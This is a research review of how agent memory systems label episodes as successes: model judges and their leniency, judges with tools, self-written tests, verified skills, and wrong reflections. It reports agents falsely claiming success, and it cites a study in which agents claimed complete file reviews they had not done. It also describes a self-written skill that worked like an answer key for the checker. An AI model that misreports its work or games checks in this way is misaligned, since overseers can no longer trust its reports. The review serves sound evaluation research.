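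| Judge | Model | What it reads besides the instruction | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified judge | GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning, text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Actions, reasoning, screenshot of the final page | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| AER | GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning, screenshot of the final page | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Simplified judge | Qwen2.5-VL | Actions, reasoning, text outline of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
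| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 70B | A model's summary of how the pages changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |

AER is the judge by Pan and colleagues that Agent Workflow Memory uses, but it runs on a newer model. Lù and colleagues designed the simplified judge themselves. Like ReasoningBank's judge, both kinds see only the final page and otherwise rely on the agent's actions and reasoning.

This leads to several typical errors. In one episode, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one. The judge, which could not see the grid of products, repeated the claim. In another episode, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that the filter was in place, which the judge also accepted.

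In other errors, the judge had the information it needed but compared it carelessly with the instruction. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never paid, and the judge described it as purchased. In a task about travel times, the agent found the answer on a map but reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the travel time was on the screen and approved the episode.

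Lù and colleagues also varied what a judge built on GPT-4o mini was given. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 62.1% with both the screenshot and the text outline, and 60.7% with no view of the final page. The page therefore contributed little to catching failures, and the judge must have based most of its approvals on the actions and the agent's reasoning.

These errors also distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 33.3% of its episodes according to experts, but 52.6% according to the GPT-4o judge. For an agent built on Llama 3.3, the figures were much closer, at 22.4% and 27.6%.

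### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that model judges approve failed episodes much more readily than they reject successful ones, a tendency they call agreement bias. They used about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. According to the benchmarks' own checking programs, the agents had succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena episodes and 22% of the OSWorld episodes. Andrade and colleagues first repaired clear errors in VisualWebArena's programs.

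Each judge received the task and all the screenshots and actions in order, then rated the episode a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial success counted as failure. In all 14 model configurations that Andrade and colleagues tested, the average verdict was more favourable than the true outcome. The table shows leniency and sensitivity for six of these configurations, first with ordinary judging and then with the two-step method that Andrade and colleagues propose.

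| Judge model | Leniency, ordinary | Leniency, two-step | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-o4, with extended reasoning | 29% | 18% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

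Andrade and colleagues found that the form of the question also affects a judge's leniency. On VisualWebArena, leniency was 64% when the judge could answer only success or failure, and 53% when it could also answer partial success. Many memory systems, including ReasoningBank, ask only for success or failure.

The obvious remedy is to spend more computation on each verdict. One way is to draw several verdicts from the same model and take the majority, but this lowered leniency on VisualWebArena only from 53% to 52%, and on OSWorld it raised it from 37% to 38%. The reason is that voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. On failed VisualWebArena episodes, a single verdict was correct only 48% of the time. If three independent verdicts are each correct with probability 0.48, the majority is correct with probability

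0.48³ + 3 × 0.48² × 0.52 ≈ 0.47

so voting makes the result very slightly worse. Real verdicts on the same episode are not independent, which leaves even less for a vote to correct.

Extended reasoning helped more, reducing leniency to 45% on VisualWebArena and 27% on OSWorld. But Andrade and colleagues found judges using their reasoning to justify flawed trajectories. In an extreme case, a judge gave reasons for approving an agent's answer that nothing in the trajectory supported.

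In two-step verification, the judge model is first given only the task and the opening screenshot, and it describes in general terms what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the agent's trajectory along with its own description and gives a verdict. The idea is that models can often state what success requires but fail to apply it when judging a plausible attempt. Writing the requirements down first gives the judge a standard that the attempt has not influenced.

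The method lowered leniency for every model, by up to 25 percentage points, and raised accuracy by up to 14 points. On VisualWebArena, it reduced leniency to 29% without extended reasoning, well below the rates with voting or longer reasoning. It also increased the ratio of sensitivity to leniency, which is the factor by which approval multiplies the odds that an episode succeeded. The ratio rose from 2.1 to 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.

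The judges also rejected a larger number of successful episodes, though some of these rejections are defensible. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of some kind might buy the first search result. If that happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's program accepts the purchase, but a two-step judge tends to reject it because the agent never compared prices. The stricter verdict may be better for a memory bank, since buying the first result is a poor strategy for agents to copy.

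Andrade and colleagues tested whether better verdicts also lead to better agents. In one experiment, an agent on VisualWebArena reflected on its attempts and tried again, as in Reflexion. Its success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds with labels from the benchmark's own program, and by up to 10.4 points with the two-step judge. With the ordinary judge, it soon stopped improving. A model judge could therefore provide about half the benefit of correct labels, but the ordinary judge lost most of that benefit by passing failed attempts.

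In a second experiment, the judge watched episodes in progress and could send the agent back to work.

| Setting | No judge | Ordinary judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot arm hanging a tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

On the robot task, the ordinary judge made the robot more likely to finish the first of two subtasks but less likely to finish both. The two-step judge used more computation. On VisualWebArena, the agent and two-step judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the agent and ordinary judge.

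### Judges that can investigate

A judge that only reads a trajectory is limited to the evidence in it. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can also gather their own evidence. It has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in three areas: web research, changes to files and databases, and office software. For the last two, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent left it in, so the judge can open files, query the database or look through the document. For research tasks, the judge can search the web. In one example, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replies that it cannot confirm the date, while a judge with a browser opens the report's page, finds 19 September and rejects the answer.

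The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity in a single number (their harmonic mean).

| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | not in the main comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | not in the main comparison |

Tools raised the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points each. With tools, DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher than every judge without them, but GPT-5 mini still scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro. The gain was largest where the trajectory doesn't show the result well. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations, where a small misplacement can decide the outcome, and less than 2 points on databases.

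An F1 score can make a lenient judge look better than it is. If half of the episodes succeeded, a judge that approved every episode would have a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. Shi and colleagues balanced successes and failures in the file and database tasks, so GPT-5 mini's F1 score of 67.3% on databases, even with tools, is hardly better than a judge would get by approving every episode in an evenly split set.

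How the judge used its access mattered more than how long it reasoned. Scores rose as Shi and colleagues allowed more rounds of interaction, especially for text documents and presentations. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4% at low reasoning effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high, and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better with extended reasoning than without it.

### Judges and agents in 2026

The best model judges now pass a smaller share of failed episodes, but this is partly because they are stricter overall. Agents' reports of their own work are still unreliable.

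The clearest sign of progress is in judging agents that use phones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 trajectories of agents using Android apps, with success labels from human annotators, and tested six kinds of judge, each running on five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best result came from a simple design that showed Gemini 3 Flash the task, the actions and 48 screenshots from across the episode. More elaborate designs from earlier benchmarks did not consistently do better.

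On one part of this collection, judges running on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate, but the GPT-5.2 judge had a precision of 93.7% and the Qwen2.5-VL judge 80.2%. If each judge filled a bank with the episodes it passed, the Qwen2.5-VL judge's bank would contain about three times the share of false successes (19.8% compared with 6.3%).

Newer judges pass fewer failed episodes on AgentRewardBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several language-model judges on 292 of the benchmark's trajectories, of which 32% had succeeded. The judges' precision was between 77% and 89%, higher than that of any judge in the original study. These figures imply that they passed at most about 9% of the failed episodes. But they also passed only 35% to 65% of the successful ones, and their F1 scores were no higher than the 75.9% that the GPT-4o judge scored on the full benchmark in 2025. The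 comparison is rough, because the two sets of trajectories differ and the newer judges saw shortened reasoning and no screenshots. It suggests that judges have become stricter more than they have become better at telling success from failure. Stricter judges suit Agent Workflow Memory better than ReasoningBank, which also learns from rejected episodes.

Agents' reports of their own success vary in reliability. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write programs to control a robot arm, then state whether they succeeded based on camera images, contact readings and the robot's state. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, or 15%. Claude Opus 5, which ran in two different software set-ups, did so in 34% and 27% of its failures. Of the attempts each model claimed as successes, 95% of Astra's were real, compared with 73% of Opus 5's in either set-up. Part of that gap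 comes from Astra's higher success rate, since it completed 55 of 75 attempts, while Opus 5 completed 37 and 34 in its two set-ups. Astra's 15% rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 failures.

Rates are much higher on long, tedious tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's input limit. The researchers used a record of every command to tell which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened even if the agent had seen only a single distinctive line of it. The agent left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27%.

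The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left work unfinished were about as likely as weaker ones to hide it. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate work to copies of themselves, but their reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest, and in the Claude family those reports became more misleading.

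An agent that misreports its review may still have succeeded, because the files it skipped may contain nothing important. To test whether skipping files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. These figures come from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce misleading reports. The rates therefore do not describe everyday tasks, but the results show that an agent's closing report can be wrong about what the agent did, even when the evidence is in its own input.

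Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias was worse when the agent was strong relative to the judge, presumably because a capable agent's failures look more like successes. A judge that works well today may therefore become more lenient if developers upgrade only the agent.

### Why failed episodes pass

Judges pass some failed episodes because they lack the evidence. For example, a judge that only reads the trajectory cannot open the shopper's order. Tools give the judge a way to get that evidence, and the gains in AJ-Bench give some idea of how much missing evidence contributes to these errors.

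Judges also approve failed episodes when they have the evidence, so missing evidence cannot fully explain their errors. Advani gave judges the trajectory and the full tau2-bench task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. The best judge scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. In the mobile study, Wang and colleagues examined the episodes that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge model, 71 of these were false approvals. In 27 of them, the judges overlooked a condition in the instruction, such as finding the nearest car park. In another 27, they accepted a partly finished task, and in the remaining 17, the screen merely looked right.

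Judges also pass failed episodes because they trust the agent's narration. Advani found that judges rated failed episodes with confident closing language as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. An overconfident agent's failures are therefore more likely to enter memory as successes than an honest agent's. Hiding the narration is easy but only partly solves the problem. When Advani removed the closing message, the best judge's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges in Andrade and colleagues' experiments never saw the agent's own text and were still lenient. The narration can also contain useful information. In the mobile study, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots made one judge slightly more accurate and did not change another's accuracy.

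If the judge and the agent have learned the same falsehood, more reasoning or a sceptical prompt is unlikely to expose it. This matters most where the judge has only its own knowledge to rely on. Asadolahi and colleagues had other models re-grade the factual answers in their bank, and the two strongest graders' errors had a correlation of 0.69. Judges that look at screenshots seem to share fewer errors. Qwen2.5-VL's judges agreed on 71 false approvals, and GPT-5-mini's judges made the same mistake with similar consistency in only 17 of them. A second model from a different family may therefore catch many errors when judging phone screens but few when judging facts from memory.

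Vague tasks limit how accurate any judge can be. Andrade and colleagues give the example of an agent that must add the cheapest opaque phone case to a cart without being told how opaque it must be. When the household robot was told to put all the objects away, several models tried to lift the television onto a shelf. People disagree about such cases too. Two experts gave the same success label to 89.3% of the trajectories they both reviewed for AgentRewardBench, and pairs of annotators in the mobile study agreed on 88.4%. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from tasks without a definite answer.

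Other tasks cannot be completed because the instruction is infeasible or the website has since changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet review 150 trajectories and judge, among other things, whether the agent, the checker or the task caused a recorded failure. The two models disagreed about the verdict or its cause in 74 cases, and human reviewers had to settle each one.

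## Self-written tests and repeated runs as evidence of success

An agent without an external verifier can get better evidence of success than a model's opinion by writing a check that a computer can run. For example, a programming agent can write tests for its own code, and an agent with a skill library can rerun a new skill before keeping it. The result of the run doesn't depend on what the model believes, but the model chose what to check, so its misunderstanding of the task can end up in the check.

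### Tests for the agent's own code

On programming problems, Reflexion has the model write up to six tests. It submits a program once it passes these tests, and otherwise reflects and revises it. Its parser checks the tests' syntax but not whether their expected outputs are correct. Suppose a problem asks for the length of a booking in days, counting both the first day and the last. If the model forgets to count both days when writing the program and the test, the program returns 4 instead of 5 for a booking from Monday to Friday, and it passes because the test also expects 4. If the model makes the mistake only in the test, a correct program fails.

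Shinn and colleagues measured both errors by comparing the results of the agent's tests with those of the benchmark's tests. Their "false positive" rate is the share of programs passing the agent's tests that were wrong. This is one minus precision, not the share of wrong programs that pass. The rate was 1.4% on HumanEval in Python, where Reflexion raised accuracy, and 16.3% on MBPP in Python, where accuracy fell. They attribute the poor result on MBPP to this difference.

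That explanation is incomplete. On MBPP problems translated into Rust, the rate was also 16%, yet accuracy rose from 71% to 75%. Approving a wrong program also cannot by itself lower accuracy below the starting point, because the agent would have submitted the same program without tests. Accuracy falls only if the agent breaks correct programs. It had many opportunities to do so on MBPP in Python, where 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct.

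The published rates make it possible to estimate how many programs fell into each group. Let q be the share of programs that passed the agent's tests. On MBPP in Python, 83.7% of those programs were correct, as were 59% of the rest, and overall accuracy was 80% before any repairs. Hence

0.80 = 0.837 · q + 0.59 · (1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.85

The table shows this calculation for all four sets of problems, assuming the rates describe the agent's first attempts. Counts are per 100 problems.

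| Problems | Passed, correct | Passed, wrong | Failed, correct | Failed, wrong | Accuracy before and after Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 67 | 1 | 13 | 19 | 80%, 91% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hard problems) | 40 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 60%, 68% |
| MBPP, Python | 71 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 80%, 77% |
| MBPP, Rust | 51 | 10 | 20 | 19 | 71%, 75% |

Reflexion can repair only the wrong programs that fail their tests, and it risks damaging the correct ones that fail. On MBPP in Python, about 6 wrong programs and 9 correct ones failed, compared with 19 wrong and 13 correct on HumanEval in Python. False successes contributed to the poor result on MBPP in Python because about 14 of the 20 wrong programs (70%) passed the agent's tests and so could not be repaired. In Rust, 10 of 29 wrong programs passed, or about a third. The published false-success rate was the same in both languages because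 it also depends on how many correct programs passed.

Shinn and colleagues considered failing a correct program the less serious error, because the agent might recognise the faulty test and leave its program alone. The three-point drop on MBPP suggests that the agent did not always do so, although part of the drop could be chance.

On the 50 hard Rust problems, the agent needed both tests and reflections to outperform the model alone. Reflecting without tests made it worse than the model, and with tests but no reflections it solved 60%, no better than the model. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the agent's fixes did not address them unless it first wrote down what had gone wrong. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, Reflexion left accuracy on HumanEval unchanged at 26%.

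Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, object that Reflexion checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them. An agent outside a benchmark would not have those tests, so Reflexion's gains might overstate what self-written tests can achieve. In describing Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues mention only the model's own tests for this check.

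### Newer measurements of self-written tests

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first showed that the models could use good tests. With detailed feedback from the benchmark's tests, two rounds of repair raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 77% to 86% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests. When the models used their own tests, debugging worked poorly on HumanEval and MBPP but showed promise on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder problems from programming competitions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to self-written tests that fail correct programs or pass incorrect ones.

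Self-written tests work less well on easy problems partly because more of the programs are already correct. Suppose a model's tests fail 10% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones. If the model solves 90 of 100 problems, 9 correct programs and 6 wrong ones fail the tests, so most of the programs it then tries to repair were already correct. If it solves 40, 4 correct programs and 36 wrong ones fail. A stronger model therefore needs more accurate tests to benefit from them.

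The results on MBPP+ also cast doubt on the ground truth in the Reflexion experiment. GPT-4o's first attempts passed MBPP's original tests on 91.5% of problems but passed the extended tests on only 76.5%, so about 16% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Reflexion's rate of false successes on MBPP was probably higher than 16.3%, because Shinn and colleagues could count only the errors that the original tests revealed.

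Chen and colleagues got better results when they dropped the expected outputs. The model instead sees how the program's variables change after each block of code and looks for a fault. This helped on both easy and hard problems, since no wrong expected output could mislead the model. However, running the program no longer produces a pass or a fail, so the model has to judge whether the program is right.

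*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes between assertions, which pass or fail, and print statements, which only show the agent a value. Coding agents that work on whole projects use both. An agent may report that it tested its fix when it has only printed some values and found them plausible. A success label based on that report is still a self-judgment, though it rests on better evidence than the agent's memory of its work.

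Tests for real software bugs are also much harder to write than tests for short functions. *REAgent* (2026) measured how often models get them right, using the reference fixes that come with three benchmarks. A correct test script had to reproduce the bug in the original code and pass once the reference fix was applied. Its checks on existing behaviour had to pass both before and after the fix. When a model wrote tests on request, 13% of its scripts met this standard. REAgent, which refines its tests over several iterations, averaged between 23% and 46%, depending on the benchmark and model.

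*REAgent* reports that even these imperfect tests improved the agents' bug fixes. During repair, an agent can treat a failed test as a clue and look further. But a test script that is more likely to be wrong than right cannot reliably show whether the work is finished, which is what a success label requires. The newer results therefore support self-written tests as a debugging aid more than as a source of labels for memory.

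### Skills written without a trial run

Skills raise the same problem over a longer period, because the agent may reuse a faulty one many times. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that agents write poor skills. It uses test scripts to check results on professional tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work. The average loss of 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues cite comes from the original experiment, in which the agent wrote down useful procedures before starting each task. Results varied across the five combinations of model and agent software. GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4.

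Li and colleagues later had one session write the skills and a fresh session attempt the task with them. The losses were much larger, although curated skills, which reviewers had checked, still helped a great deal.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
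| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

These figures do not show that agents have become worse at writing skills, because the models, the procedure and the tasks all changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current set of 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found only 79 in common, some with new instructions or test environments. Each model is also missing between 3 and 8 of its 261 runs with self-written skills, which could account for up to about 3 points of the loss.

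Both experiments differ from Voyager, which saves a program to its skill library only after running it in the game and getting its critic's approval. In the later SkillsBench experiment, the session that wrote the skills was instructed not to solve the task, so the skills came from the model's prior assumptions about such tasks and a look at the files. No attempt had succeeded or failed, so there was no success label to get wrong. The results show the downside of storing procedures that nobody has tried, but not whether skills drawn from successful episodes would have helped.

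Li and colleagues read a few of the runs to find out what went wrong. In ten of the twelve runs they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills, so the content of the skills cannot explain those results. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. In one case, the agent correctly converted a 3D model during the writing session, but kept the file in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task in that session. The run ended before the solving session produced anything.

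Other skills presented mistakes as fact. For a task about a 3D scan, one skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. A trial run might not have exposed the mistake, since the script ran without errors and its arithmetic was correct. Li and colleagues add that the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading, so the ground truth was itself debatable.

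The clearest success was a skill for fixing a web page that shifted around as it loaded. The skill solved a task that the curated skill did not, but this success was suspicious too, because the skill listed the exact components at fault and the labels that the checker would look for. That made it closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure. If the agent had tested the skill by repeating the same task, the skill would have passed easily.

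### Running a skill again before storing it

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction, a method for web agents that adds skills to a library only after a second run. If a model judge decides that an episode succeeded, a model turns parts of the trajectory into short Python functions. The model then rewrites the trajectory to call these functions in place of the original clicks and keystrokes, and the system runs the new version.

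In one example, the agent has to count the reviews in a shop's management system that contain the word "satisfied". The model writes one function that opens the reviews page and another that searches it. The original trajectory ended with a message giving the answer, 2. Replaying that message would give the right answer even if both functions were broken, so the system cuts everything after the last call to a new function and has the agent finish the task from there.

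The new functions enter the library only if the second run meets three conditions:

- the model judge decides that the run completed the task
- the run used at least one of the new functions
- every call to a new function changed something on the website

Agent Skill Induction's conditions are demanding. New functions met them in 15.6% of turns, while Agent Workflow Memory, which stores workflows as text without re-running them, added workflows in 31.4%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agent Skill Induction succeeded on 40.4% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.3% for Agent Workflow Memory and 32.7% for an agent without memory.

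Part of this advantage comes from being able to call a skill as a single action. To separate this effect from that of verification, Wang and colleagues converted the verified skills back into text and gave them to the agent as advice. On the shopping site, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with this advice, close to the 40.1% it reached by calling the skills directly. With unverified text, it succeeded on 32.6% in this comparison and 34.8% in the main experiment. Verification therefore seems to account for most of the gain, though the verified skills were also more general and had fewer redundant steps.

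A second run is good at exposing functions that crash, click the wrong button or depend on a detail of the first attempt. It is much less likely to expose a mistaken idea of success, because the same model judge assesses both runs. If the agent that changed the shopper's address book instead of her order turned that procedure into a function, the function would run without errors and change the website. The judge would see the same saved address and confirmation as before, so all three conditions would be met.

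A second verdict adds more evidence when its errors are more independent of the first verdict's errors. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and a judge approves 90% of the successes (its sensitivity) and 30% of the failures (its leniency), one approval gives a precision of 67%. A second approval with independent errors would triple the odds of success again, from 2:1 to 6:1, and raise precision to 86%. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes both times, precision stays at 67%.

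A skill that passes may also work only where the agent learned it. Wang and colleagues tried skills from WebArena's simulated shop on the website of Target, an American retailer. The product-search skill still worked, but the sorting one did not, because it relied on a drop-down menu and Target's site uses a sidebar. The agents usually noticed the mismatch and avoided the skill.

### A fresh agent as the tester

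*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter form of repetition for robots. A coding agent writes a program for a task and runs it in a simulator, which records every call to the robot's functions, with images from before and after each call. In one episode, the robot found a radio on a table but could not reach it. The record showed that the program was sending it to a point within about 20 cm of the table's edge, where collision avoidance blocked it. The agent changed the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

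The agent then writes up the repair as a proposed skill, describing the signs of the problem, when to use the repair and sometimes a sketch of the code. A new agent receives only this proposal and attempts the original task on some of the practice layouts. It marks each part of the proposal as sound, defective or untested. The repair enters the library only if the new agent reproduces the success.

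This procedure addresses two weaknesses of Agent Skill Induction. The simulator's programmed check decides whether the robot succeeded, so a repeated run cannot simply repeat a model's misjudgment. The new agent has not seen the first agent's work, so the test checks whether the written advice is complete enough for another agent to follow. The library also records the task, practice layouts and test result behind each skill.

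However, a strong agent might complete the task without the proposed skill, so repeating a success is weak evidence that the skill helped. For example, ASPIRE running on Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 99% of trials on ten tasks when it started with an empty library. A comparison run without the skill would provide better evidence.

The library as a whole appeared useful to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6. With this model and skills from 90 practice tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of trials on longer tasks it had not practised, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent. Its success rate rose as the library grew. But Lu and colleagues did not measure how much of this benefit depended on the verifier. Their ablations removed the simulator's detailed records and the search for alternative programs, but kept the verifier's admission check.

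The results also show why each stored program needs its own test. Three independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 each produced a program for opening a middle drawer, and all three programs were tested on the same 50 new layouts. One succeeded every time and the other two never did. An agent's success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the next program it writes for that task will work.

ASPIRE tests a skill only when it enters the library. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that skills may later become outdated, redundant or misleading for a new task. Repeating the test is fairly easy in a simulator, which can restore the starting position and check the outcome automatically. With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene, and success is harder to establish. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical systems,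 describes a test of 13 model-based detectors of robot failures. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77.

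## Wrong explanations of why an episode succeeded or failed

A success label records only whether an episode achieved its task, but many memory systems also store an explanation of why it succeeded or failed. The explanation is harder to get right because an episode can contain dozens of actions but has only one outcome. An agent can therefore draw a false lesson from a correctly labeled episode. A misattribution is a wrong explanation of what caused a success or failure.

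In the example of the shopper who wanted her latest order sent to her office, suppose a program checks the shop's database and correctly labels the episode a failure. The agent might blame a slow website, which didn't cause the failure, or advise saving the new address twice, which would repeat its mistake. Now suppose an employee notices the new address and redirects the order by hand. The episode then deserves a success label, but an agent that attributes the success to saving the address has learned a habit that worked only by luck.

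### Reflections about the wrong task

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, reanalysed public logs of Reflexion to see whether its reflections explained its failures. In the logs, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks up to 15 times each, and needed at least one reflection on 50 of them. The failure labels came from ALFWorld's simulator, so there is little reason to doubt them.

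Dixit and colleagues first measured how often the agent repeated itself. For each task, they calculated

repetition rate = near-copies of earlier reflections / (number of reflections − 1)

A reflection counts as a near-copy if its text similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five reflections and two of them are near-copies, the near-copy rate is 2/4, or 0.5, because the first reflection has no earlier one to copy. Dixit and colleagues call the memory for a task "frozen" when this rate is at least 0.5, as it was for 16 of the 50 tasks (32%).

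An agent may repeat a correct diagnosis that it cannot act on, so a repeated reflection is not necessarily false. Dixit and colleagues therefore also checked whether each reflection named the object the task was about, and none of the 121 reflections for the 16 frozen tasks did.

In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object. In a task to examine a mug under a desk lamp, the agent spent its first three attempts following a search route that suited a different room.

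Reflections on programming problems can go wrong in a similar way. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the Reflexion experiments on HumanEval and HotpotQA. One HumanEval problem, "double_the_difference", asks for the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference of the elements, and it rewrote the program accordingly. It probably took this idea from the function's name. The attempt was correctly labelled a failure, but the reflection replaced the specification with a wrong one and took the second attempt further from the goal.

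Ozer and colleagues found that reflections often repeated the original faulty reasoning or added new arguments for it, although they did not count how often. They replaced the single reflecting model with several critics, all GPT-3.5 but with different roles, such as test engineer and code reviewer. Another model call combined the critiques into one reflection. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 76.4% to 82.6%, with roughly three times as many model calls. Part of the gain may come from an extra attempt, since the version with critics had three attempts per problem and their replication of Reflexion had two.

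Some bad reflections follow an incorrect label. On one HotpotQA question, the agent answered "Stone Brewing Co", and the exact-match check rejected it because the reference answer was "Stone Brewing". The agent then looked for a mistake it had not made. By its fifth attempt, it was repeating searches until it ran out of steps without giving an answer.

### Limits of the log evidence

None of the 121 reflections named the right object, but this is an imperfect test of whether a reflection is correct. A reflection can be correct without naming the object, as when the agent notes that it should have opened the fridge first, and it can name the object but give the wrong cause. The tomato reflections clearly concern the wrong task, but the others may include some sound advice.

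Another concern is that Dixit and colleagues took the correct objects from the names of the task files. If logs were paired with the wrong file names, such as the log of a tomato task with the name of a mug task, the result would look much the same. Comparing the reflections with the instruction recorded in each log would show whether this had happened.

The 16 frozen tasks also took the agent more attempts than the others, and across all 50 tasks the repetition rate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of attempts. Some of this correlation is built in, because an agent that succeeds after one or two failures has written too few reflections to repeat itself much. Task difficulty could also cause both the repetition and the extra attempts.

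To test whether the memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first attempt and did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the original agent's reflections must have held it back, because it had needed seven and eight attempts to solve those two tasks.

Those attempt counts are probably reflection counts, because the figures for all 16 tasks add up to exactly 121, the number of reflections. Dixit and colleagues describe them as attempts needed to solve the tasks, but also state that the original agent solved none of the 16.

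A more basic problem with the comparison is that a Reflexion agent has no reflections to read on its first attempt at a task. So the original agent had no memory when it first failed the two tasks, and the new agent solved them under the same condition. Chance or a change in the model or software must explain that difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the reflections did harm, even on these two tasks.

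The model is also old. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with GPT-4o mini, all 142 of its reflections named the right object. Yet the agent solved only two tasks, the same two that the agent without memory solved. In one task, it copied the numbered plans from its reflections into its actions, and the simulator could not execute them.

### Feedback that identifies the mistake

Dixit and colleagues, who compared four benchmarks using the Reflexion logs, attribute frozen reflections to pass-or-fail feedback. An agent that knows only that it failed has to guess which of its many actions was responsible, whereas a failed unit test shows an input for which the program gave the wrong result.

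| Benchmark | Feedback | Tasks with frozen reflections |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%), by a different measure |
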